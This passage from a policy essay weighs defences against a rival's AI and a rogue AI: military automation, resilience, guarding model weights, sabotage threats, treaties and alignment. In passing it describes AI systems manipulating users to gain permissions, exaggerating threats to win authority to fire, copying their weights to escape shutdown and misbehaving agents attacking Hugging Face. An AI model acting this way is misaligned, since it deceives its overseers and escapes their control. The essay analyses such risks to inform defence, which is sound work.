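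The invented figures can illustrate how much a rival's choice should matter. If a country loses 10 when its rival automates and it does not, and automating as well restores the balance, then automating is worth 10 instead of 5. It is then worth the risk if the chance of misalignment is no more than 2.5 per cent.

- Below 1.25 per cent, the country should automate whatever its rival does.
- Between 1.25 and 2.5 per cent, it should automate only if its rival does.
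- Above 2.5 per cent, it should hold back even if its rival goes ahead.

The argument that a rival will not wait is therefore decisive only in the middle range. In that range, both countries would do better if neither automated. At 2 per cent, if both automated, each would have an expected loss of 8 from its own AI and no advantage over the other. An agreement not to automate would be hard to verify, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a pilot's order.

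Even if the chance is below 1.25 per cent, both countries can end up worse off. At 1 per cent, each gains by automating, but if both automate, their advantages cancel out and each has an expected loss of 4. A country could lose even more if its rival's AI is misaligned, since that AI may attack both countries.

Hegseth named the project to create the new command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. A lead in drones may be even shorter if the rival can copy the software.

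The pressure to automate can also come from the AI itself. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access and permissions. An AI that writes a general's threat assessments could exaggerate the enemy's speed to get permission to fire without human approval.

### Designs that keep most of the gain

The choice is seldom between full automation and none. The designs compared here use invented figures and leave out the cost of building them.

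| Design | Gain against a rival | Average extra loss if the AI is misaligned | Net gain if *m* is 1% | Net gain if *m* is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI in charge of all defences | 5 | 400 | 1 | −15 |
| Separate narrow systems with manual fallback | 4 | 40 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Passive defences, with no AI in command | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

On these figures, giving up a fifth of the protection to cut the possible damage by nine-tenths is clearly worthwhile, but it would not be if narrow systems lost most of their value against a fast attacker.

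#### Narrow systems

Some defences need speed but very little intelligence. The Phalanx gun, which has protected American warships since around 1980, can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. It can shoot at the wrong target, but it cannot plan a campaign, recruit an accomplice or persuade an officer to extend its range.

An AI that defends networks is harder to restrict to a narrow role. Some of the AI defenders tested on simulated networks had administrator access to every machine, which a commander should hesitate to give an AI. One compromise is to let the AI disconnect a suspicious computer immediately but require a person to approve changes to passwords, backups or monitoring. A false alarm then wastes some working time, and the AI cannot lock its supervisors out. Stix and colleagues recommend working out everything an AI could do with a given kind of access before granting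 it, including actions that nobody intends the AI to take.

#### Models from different makers

A commander could require two unrelated AI models to agree before recommending a strike on another country. If each model wrongly recommends a strike in 1 per cent of crises, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only 0.01 per cent. But if each misses 5 per cent of real attacks, requiring both to agree raises the share missed to almost 10 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to require agreement for strikes abroad, but to let either model alone sound an alarm or send people to shelters.

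Payne's results give mixed support to this idea. The three companies' models behaved quite differently, and the one that avoided all-out war might have objected when another chose it. But all three refused every concession, so a leader who consulted them about a compromise could have received the same bad advice from each. If local commands chose their own suppliers, as Buterin's call for locally run security implies, they would also have to check that those suppliers had not built on the same underlying model.

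#### Manual fallback

A manual fallback works only if people practise it. Crews could regularly run a base's defences with the AI switched off, on days the AI cannot predict. The off switch has to bypass the AI's own network. Commanders could measure how much performance falls in each drill. If the base would be helpless without the AI, they would learn that they depend on it too much while there is still time to retrain people. These drills cost money and leave the base somewhat weaker while they last, so commanders under pressure will be tempted to cancel them.

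#### Passive defences

Aircraft shelters, spare runways, buried cables, decoys and stocks of parts work without AI, so their benefits don't depend on anyone having solved alignment. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 20 per cent without automation, and shelters reduce the damage from such an attack by 15 per cent. The expected saving is 0.2 × 15 = 3 per cent of the damage a successful attack would do without shelters.

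Passive defences such as shelters also reduce the value of automation. With the shelters in place, a successful attack causes a loss of 85 instead of 100, so cutting its chance by 5 percentage points reduces the expected loss by 4.25 instead of 5. The highest acceptable chance of misalignment therefore falls from 1.25 to about 1.06 per cent, unless the shelters also limit the damage a misaligned AI could do. But passive defences cannot shoot anything down, and a rival that can attack every week will eventually wear them out. Most armed forces will also want some automated interceptors, which they can keep separate from the systems that command an attack.

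## Support for resilience among security hawks and people worried about loss of control

Security hawks, people worried about loss of control and people who doubt superintelligence scenarios recommend many of the same resilience measures in their own texts. Advocates of resilience hope these groups can agree on measures for power grids, hospitals and vaccines, just as a general who wants more automated weapons and a researcher who fears them can both support building aircraft shelters. However, the American government has been shrinking the agency that delivers several of the measures these groups recommend.

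### What each group asks for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about winning a race with other countries. It calls for faster innovation, more data centres and electricity, and exports of American AI. But it also recommends a centre for sharing warnings about AI threats to critical infrastructure, better preparation for AI incidents, and a rule that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

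Jackson points out that the plan seldom treats managing risk as a way to gain an advantage. The main exception is its aim of leading the world in evaluating advanced models for security risks. China's policy for spreading AI through its economy includes early warning and emergency response, and the European Union's AI Act focuses heavily on safety, but he found that neither presents resilience as a competitive strength. He wrote his paper to persuade such governments, so it isn't evidence that they already agree with him.

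#### How a runner-up could overtake the leader

Jackson divides competition in AI into a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon of using it. The winner of the sprint starts benefiting first, but also starts suffering from accidents. He expects accidents to be a normal part of using AI, drawing on Charles Perrow's argument that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. The country with the largest net benefit over the whole marathon wins.

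In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower eventually overtakes the leader. How long this takes depends on how large the costs are relative to the benefits. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 95, so the leader nets 5 a year. The runner-up starts three years later, but its accidents cost only 90.25 a year, so it nets 9.75. Its total passes the leader's a little over six years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, the leader nets 80 and the runner-up 81, and the runner-up catches up 243 years after the leader started.

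The argument is therefore much stronger if accidents offset most of AI's benefits, and a minister who expects few accidents has little reason to accept it. Jackson's scenarios also do not include human extinction or global destruction. But they allow for AI systems that disrupt infrastructure to gain more power, so his idea of an accident overlaps with some forms of loss of control.

Many of his proposals would help against either threat. He wants infrastructure that can run without AI, fast investigation of incidents, and limits on how many actions an AI agent can take per hour. He also wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off other customers. Operators would currently struggle to identify that AI among all the others. If they could, the mildest form of containment would be less disruptive, and leaders would have less reason to delay it.

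George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, goes further in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He calls for a civil defence programme with local stocks of food, fuel and medicine, in case an AI-enabled attack hits many regions at once. He also suggests that perhaps people should not build superintelligence, so his concern extends beyond competition with China.

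#### The case from loss of control

Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because he thinks it is politically easier than a pause in AI development. Governments can start hardening infrastructure now, whereas nobody has solved alignment and a pause would face strong opposition. But he expects some of his measures to be harder than others. Plans for shutting down networks or power would need national-security authorisation, unlike automatic circuit breakers.

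Others who worry about loss of control think resilience is far from enough. MIRI, for example, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its members could support better protection for hospitals without expecting it to prevent an AI takeover.

#### The case from people who doubt superintelligence scenarios

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove this constraint. They think some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same, and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down.

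Kapoor and Narayanan make more specific proposals in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that for years automated tools have been finding flaws faster than humans, and that defenders adapted because they could use the same tools.

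That precedent is more reassuring about a rival's AI than about a rogue AI. The older tools searched for flaws when someone ran them, and none of them organised an attack on another company to improve its own test score. The essay is about misuse by people, so its case for resilience applies little to an AI that already has a login.

This group's optimism is also in some tension with how quickly AI appears to be entering infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), an earlier statement of the view, argued that safety concerns keep AI's adoption in high-stakes work decades behind its invention. One of its examples was a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and is being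 adopted faster than safeguards are put in place. If this is right, slow adoption will protect power and water systems less than Kapoor and Narayanan expected.

### Measure by measure

The table summarises positions in these texts and in those of Stix and colleagues, who study loss of control. People within each group differ, and an entry of "little said" does not mean they would object.

| Measure | Focused on competition | Focused on loss of control | Doubtful of superintelligence scenarios |
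| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securing infrastructure software | Support | Support | Support |
| Screening DNA orders | Support | Mostly support | Support |
| Running infrastructure without AI | Jackson supports | Support | Little said |
| Reserves of food and medicine | Franco supports; Action Plan says little | Support | Little said |
| Emergency shutdown of networks or power | Little said | Gruetzemacher supports preparing for it | Little said |
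| Strict limits on AI in the armed forces | Action Plan promotes wider use | Support | Little said |
| Restrictions on open-weight models | Divided | Many support | Oppose |
| Slowing AI development | Mostly oppose | Divided over how far to go | Oppose as the main defence |

All three groups support the first two measures, and both are specific enough to put into a law or a budget. The groups agree less on measures that matter mainly if the AI is misaligned. Shutdown plans and limits on military AI can also protect a country against one threat while weakening it against the other.

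### Where agreement ends

#### Open-weight models

The Action Plan encourages American open-weight models, partly because they could become standards that other countries build on. Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose restricting them. They argue that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would require licences and government control over what researchers publish. They compare this with American controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Courts and officials eventually rolled those controls back, and encryption then became the basis of online banking.

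Franco wants background checks, psychological screening and continuous monitoring for people who use the most dangerous models. For some sensitive tasks, two people would have to approve what the AI does. Such rules would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, argues that AI will probably end up helping cyberdefenders more than attackers, so spreading it widely is at least as important as restricting it. It considers the balance less clear for biological weapons, where limits on what models will answer can buy time to build physical defences. This suggests that governments could compromise by restricting models' biological knowledge more tightly than their hacking ability, but that would satisfy few people who fear that an open-weight model could itself go rogue.

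#### Military uses

The Action Plan calls for the armed forces to adopt AI widely, and military power is one of the five races in Jackson's "pentathlon". Stix and colleagues, by contrast, want each system to have only the access its task requires. Both sides could accept a single-purpose automatic gun on a ship, but they might not both accept a general-purpose AI that connects several military commands.

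The two sides might agree on transparency inside the armed forces. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require an AI "bill of materials", a list of components, for every AI product the Pentagon buys. If the list named the underlying model, commanders could check whether two supposedly independent systems use the same one and might fail together. The same bill would authorise contractors to run offensive cyber operations, which many people worried about loss of control would find much harder to support.

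#### A substitute for limits on development

Kapoor and Narayanan treat resilience largely as an alternative to strict limits on AI models. They accept some milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, because these can give defenders time to prepare. They also think relying on restrictions makes a country fragile, since one discovery that made training cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective.

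People who expect a takeover can accept that last point and still reject the conclusion. Resilience may have no effect above a certain level of AI capability, and a few months' delay could then be very valuable. A bill that funded hardening without addressing limits on AI could win votes from both security hawks and people worried about loss of control, but it would probably lose the second group if the funding came in exchange for a ban on such limits.

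#### Who pays

Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience partly because it does not impose costs on AI companies. Critics of those companies may see this as a flaw, because hospitals, utilities and taxpayers then pay for protection against the companies' products. Buterin's proposal for legal liability would shift some of the cost back to developers.

Leaving each business to protect itself may not work either. Jackson describes a weakest-link problem that researchers identified after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Suppose two connected firms each have a 10 per cent chance of a direct attack, and an attack on an unprotected firm spreads to the other. A firm can lose 100, but only once. Protection costs 9.5 and stops direct attacks but not those that spread from the other firm.

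Protection costs each firm 9.5. A firm whose partner is protected gains by buying it, because it reduces the firm's expected loss by 10. If the partner is unprotected, protection cuts the firm's risk only from 19 to 10 per cent, which saves 9, less than the cost. Both firms can therefore stay unprotected, with an expected loss of 19 each, even though they could both be safe for 9.5 each.

A regulation or subsidy could solve this. Insurers could also help by charging unprotected firms more, but they need some estimate of the risk. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to estimate the cost of severe AI incidents, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. These estimates would be rough, especially for a rogue AI, but they would give companies a financial reason to discuss the risk.

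### What governments and donors have paid for

For 2027, the Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion for national defence, 44 per cent more than before, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. It asked for $2.49 billion for CISA, the civilian cyber agency. Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* puts that at $386 million, or 13.4 per cent, below the agency's 2025 level. The defence budget would spend $386 million in a little over two hours. (Some reports give the cut as $707 million, a figure that appears to leave out increases elsewhere in the agency.)

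The military budget does not fill the gap, because the Pentagon is not responsible for defending all of the country's networks. That job falls largely to CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). In August 2026, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators, saying they were redundant. Some water utilities have only a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in their spare time.

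The details of the 2027 request matter more than the total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would:

- cut security tests of critical infrastructure by about 60 per cent, or as many as 240 tests, to save $19.3 million;
- remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities;
- take $18.5 million, most of its budget, from a centre that studies how failures spread between sectors.

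On these figures, each test costs about $80,000, which seems cheap for finding a way into a power company before an attacker does. The third cut is particularly awkward because officials in RAND's crisis exercises did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable. Some spending would rise, including $66 million more for equipment that protects the federal government's own networks.

These cuts are not good evidence that hawks object to hardening. CISA had support from both parties until it became involved in disputes over the 2020 election. Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs publicly said the election had been secure. Congress also reduced the administration's earlier proposed cut of $495 million to about $300 million. But if support for civilian cyberdefence were strong, water companies would be less likely to lose their free security tests because of a dispute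 about elections.

Pandemic preparedness has had similar trouble. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to design against a new virus. Officials said they did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, so the dispute was more about vaccines than about AI.

#### Europe and private donors

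European governments have promised more money, mostly because of Russia. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5 per cent of their national income on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go on protecting infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. This category is so broad that Italian ministers suggested counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily. For Britain, 1.5 per cent of national income is about £45 billion a year.

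In June 2025, Britain also announced £1 billion for a national biosecurity centre. Its main purpose is to protect animals and farming from disease, but its laboratories could also help in an outbreak that began with a deliberate release. These sums are far larger than the AI Security Institute's grants of up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. Governments seem to spend much more on resilience when it also serves an army or farmers than when they fund it as part of AI policy.

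The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is less of an exception than it looks, because it covers health and curing diseases as well as AI resilience, and the money may not have been spent yet. A foundation tied to an AI company may also prefer resilience to policies that would slow the company down. That would not make its projects less useful, but it is a reason to check whether they include defences against the company's own AI.

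### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked much more often about regulating AI than about hardening power grids or stockpiling medicine. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Large majorities in both parties supported keeping the rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation focused on competition with China.

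This poll shows that voters of both parties care about AI safety, but its question was about rules, not about paying for resilience measures such as a generator. Limits on AI were popular in the poll, which casts doubt on the assumption that resilience must be easier to win support for. Opposition to limits may come more from companies and officials than from voters.

Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500 per cent in a year. Some of those people may have wanted to know how to keep an office running when a chatbot fails, rather than how to withstand an attack by a rival's AI or a rogue one.

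### Whether the agreement is real

The groups may really agree on the measures without anyone fighting hard for them. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a plausible explanation. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Restrictions also have an obvious target, whereas an attack that fails because someone fixed a water company's software doesn't make the news.

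Renewing the law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks is a priority for both parties and for industry, yet Starks reports that one senator, Rand Paul, has been the biggest obstacle. The law expires on 11 December 2026, the same day as the stopgap funding for CISA. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) describes how a funding gap delayed a rule that would make infrastructure operators report major cyber incidents within 72 hours.

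The other possibility is that people agree only because "resilience" is vague. To an air force, it can mean more automated defences, while to Gruetzemacher it includes being able to switch such systems off. NATO's definition is almost broad enough to cover both. If the word were replaced with a list of specific measures, some of the support would disappear.

Each explanation fits different measures. Vagueness cannot explain the support for DNA screening or for securing infrastructure software, because all three groups name those measures and the United States tightened its screening rules in November 2026. Those measures lack a backer with enough power to insist on funding. The groups disagree about the substance of shutdown plans, open-weight models and military AI, and a larger budget would not resolve that.

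The November elections may help with the first problem. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the likely chair of the House homeland security committee, Bennie Thompson, promises to help CISA rehire staff and to direct more support to water systems. He talks about AI-enabled cyberattacks but not rogue AI. If Congress restores the security tests, water companies will be harder to break into, even if the tests' supporters weren't thinking of rogue AI. But Thompson's plans would do little about an AI that a water company itself has installed.

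## Other policies that help against both threats

Bringing back free security tests for water companies would use money and political effort that could go to other policies against dangerous AI. Calling resilience uniquely robust means claiming that none of those policies does as well against both threats. Four questions about each policy help check this claim: does it reduce the danger from a rival's AI, does it reduce the danger from a rogue AI, can one country adopt it alone, and how might it backfire?

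### Guarding the models

An AI model's weights are a very large file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, explains why a thief would want it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who had the weights of a model like it could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words, with no restrictions or monitoring. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

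Guarding the weights also makes it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself to computers its developer does not control. In July, OpenAI could shut down its misbehaving agents because they were running on its own machines, but it couldn't have shut down a copy running in another country.

A model's large file size helps the developer defend against both threats. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, and the only connection out of the secure area carries one megabyte per second. Copying the whole file would take about 23 days, even if nothing else used the connection, which gives the developer time to notice.

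A company or country can do this without anyone else's consent, and there is plenty left to do. RAND's scale of protection has five levels. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, while level 5, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December that put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described state attackers using previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no leading developer could meet that standard.

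Engineers have some idea of what level 5 would require. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building divided into strictly separated parts, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat this security as a national responsibility rather than leave it to the companies.

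The best objection to securing model weights is that a rival may not need to steal them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones, a method known as distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. A spy could also memorize a training method. RAND considers such insights harder to protect than weights, though it thinks companies can still reduce the risk substantially.

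Distillation makes guarding a model's weights less effective against a rival than against a rogue AI, which needs its own weights to keep running elsewhere. The bigger gap with a rogue AI is that it can do a lot of damage without copying its weights elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never had to move theirs. Guarding weights also doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

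Tight security could backfire by keeping out independent testers as well as spies. A company could avoid this by letting testers work inside the secure area, though that would be less convenient.

### Threatening to sabotage each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a policy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might use covert operations to degrade a model's training or, at the extreme, attack the data centres.

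The strongest part of the argument for deterrence by sabotage closely resembles the case for resilience. A state that builds and controls a superintelligence threatens its rivals, while one that loses control of it threatens everybody. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, so they don't need to decide which outcome is more likely. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from racing, and the risk of both outcomes falls.

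Critics such as Mazarr doubt that the threat would be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he also points out that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps. A government may wait too long for a clear sign, or act on an unclear one and start a war over nothing. The threat could even encourage racing, since a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

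The risk of a mistaken attack adds up quickly. If, hypothetically, each of two countries has a 5 per cent chance per year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one such attack within five years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend ways to make the arrangement safer, including clearly communicated steps of escalation, more transparency about data centres, and building data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce the number of mistakes and the deaths from each one. A country can make the threat on its own, but several of these measures need the rival's cooperation, so it cannot make the arrangement stable by itself.

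Sabotage also works poorly against a rogue AI that has already spread, because destroying the original data centre would leave the copies running. Covertly degrading a rival's training run is risky too, because the rival might end up with a less predictable AI and not know why.

Mazarr wants resilience to replace these threats as the centre of policy. His policy also includes pledges not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind, so even he doesn't expect resilience to be enough by itself.

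### Agreeing to limit development

An agreement not to build superintelligence would reduce both dangers if every leading AI country kept it, because a rival that is not building superintelligence can neither use it nor lose control of it.

People disagree about how much time such an agreement would have to provide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs a deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

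The obvious objection is that China has to agree and then comply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he supports coordinating with China on safety and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline resembles the back channel officials wanted in RAND's crisis exercises, but it does not limit anyone's AI development.

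Some in China are also suspicious of American calls for restraint. When Anthropic called in June for AI companies to slow or pause development, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. Chinese officials who see such appeals as marketing are unlikely to slow down because of them.

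Inspection could partly replace trust. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking these chips and checking that owners have really retired old ones. But the tools for a full agreement don't exist yet, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

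Inspectors would not have to be perfect. If they have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a secret project, and the project needs four years, they have a 76 per cent chance of finding it before it finishes. If the project starts from a stolen model and needs only one year, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Guarding model weights against theft would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce.

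An agreement backfires if one side cheats successfully while the other complies, because the cheater may end up with the only superintelligence. A country with hardened infrastructure would be better able to survive that, at least for a while.

### Slowing down alone

A company or country can slow its AI development without anyone else's agreement. In November 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away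 from advancing its models' capabilities.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The two claims are compatible because a company can lose its place in a race during a six-week delay while its internal research continues.

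Waiting periods appear to do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones. The table shows the estimated delays if developers kept to the waiting periods as AI took over more of the research.

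| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (first two estimates: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

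A delay of 126 days is useful for some defences and almost useless for others. In that time, a utility that installs updates every 90 days could install one more round of them, and a laboratory that met the 100-day target could make a vaccine, but nobody could rebuild a power grid. A delay of two or three days would hardly help with any of these.

Slowing down alone may do harm when there is a rival. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so 126 days would use up between a third and 70 per cent of the lead if China kept its pace. The loss might be smaller if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, because they would slow down too with less to copy. Counting on this would be risky, since nobody knows how fast they could go without American models.

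A short delay can still be useful for other reasons. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is good practice for longer ones. He also recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

### Making AI systems trustworthy

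Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It can make a rogue AI less likely, whereas a generator only limits the damage. It also makes other defences more valuable, because governments could use AI to build them with much less fear of sabotage.

Better alignment does not disarm a rival, and it could even help a hostile state by making its AI weapons more obedient. That is a reason to keep alignment methods secret, but secrecy also prevents other developers from using them to reduce the risk of a rogue AI. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI. The chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. If one developer halves its own risk with a method it keeps secret, the total falls only to about 23 per cent. If all three use the method, it falls to about 14 per cent. A rogue AI built in China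 could attack American hospitals, so the United States has some reason to want Chinese AI to obey its makers.

Amodei hopes that competition will spread such methods, because other companies copy practices that attract good staff. This requires no treaty, but it helps only if the methods work. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If researchers wrongly believe they have succeeded, governments may give AI systems power that they would otherwise have withheld.

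### Objections to resilience itself

#### People may take more risks

Seatbelts helped society adapt to cars, but they are also the standard example in arguments about risk compensation, the idea that people who feel safer behave more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had led people to drive less carefully. He estimated that this cancelled out almost all of the lives the rules would have saved and moved some of the danger onto pedestrians.

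Later studies mostly found much weaker effects. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that seatbelt laws had reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. A 2019 review of 23 studies found little or no support for the idea that bicycle helmets make cyclists reckless. But in an experiment in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because their drivers took advantage of the better brakes. Drivers notice better brakes at every bend, while they easily forget that they are wearing a seatbelt. The flood defences that drew more people onto flood plains are another example of protection leading people to take more risk.

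With AI, the people who take the extra risk may not be the ones protected. An AI company might release a model earlier because hospitals have generators, much as the drivers Peltzman studied endangered pedestrians. Bernardi and colleagues present something like this as an advantage, arguing that a better-adapted society could allow more uses of AI, and more open release of models, without unacceptable harm.

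That can be a fair trade, but it leaves little margin against rogue AI. The shared defence in the earlier worked example cuts the loss from a state's attack by 0.3 and from a rogue AI's by 0.1. A rise in the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 14.3 per cent would cancel the benefit against a state, while a rise to 11.1 per cent would be enough for a rogue AI. Companies' caution also affects the chance of a rogue AI far more directly than it affects a foreign government's decision to attack.

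Greater resilience is unlikely to make many AI companies move faster, because competition is the main reason they hurry. The bigger worry is that a government might relax its rules because officials say the country is ready. Legislators could guard against this by setting model safety standards that do not loosen as society's defences improve.

#### It may replace prevention

Resilience can also take money and attention from policies that stop dangerous AI from being built. Evidence from climate policy suggests this risk is real. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax if they could also choose to enroll households in green electricity by default, a painless measure that seemed to give them false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Resilience has a similar appeal for politicians who would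 rather not regulate AI companies.

However, the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. Supporters of resilience could be just as open about how little a generator would do against a superintelligence. Climate policy also shows that governments can fund both prevention and adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, although that figure doesn't show whether adaptation took money away from cutting emissions.

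The two compete more for some resources than for others. An engineer who maintains hospital generators would not otherwise be doing alignment research. But a legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years, and whatever that law leaves out may have to wait.

#### Its tools also help attackers

An AI that finds flaws in a water company's software can find them for an attacker too. But refusing to build such tools would not keep them from attackers, because the ability comes with general progress in AI. Defenders therefore need to use them early. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026) describes an open letter with more than 100 signatories that makes this point. The argument is weaker for organisations that are slow to install repairs. Air filters, food reserves and hand-operated valves don't help attackers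 find flaws, so the risk of misuse applies to only some resilience measures.

### Whether resilience is uniquely robust

The entries in this table are judgements, and most would change if AI became much more capable.

| Policy | Helps against a rival's AI? | Helps against a rogue AI? | Can one country do it alone? | How it might backfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience | Yes, against many attacks | Partly, and little against a superintelligence | Yes | Developers or regulators become less careful |
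| Guarding model weights | Partly; distillation gets around it | Partly; an AI can do harm from inside | Yes | Testers lose access |
| Threats of sabotage | Perhaps, if rivals believe them | Only before the AI spreads | It can threaten, but not ensure stability | A false alarm starts a war |
| Verified agreement | Yes, while everyone complies | Yes, while everyone complies | No | A cheat gets ahead |
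| Slowing alone | Little, and it may hurt | A little | Yes | A rival overtakes |
| Alignment research | Very little directly | Yes, if developers use it | Yes, but others must adopt the results | False confidence; more obedient enemy weapons |

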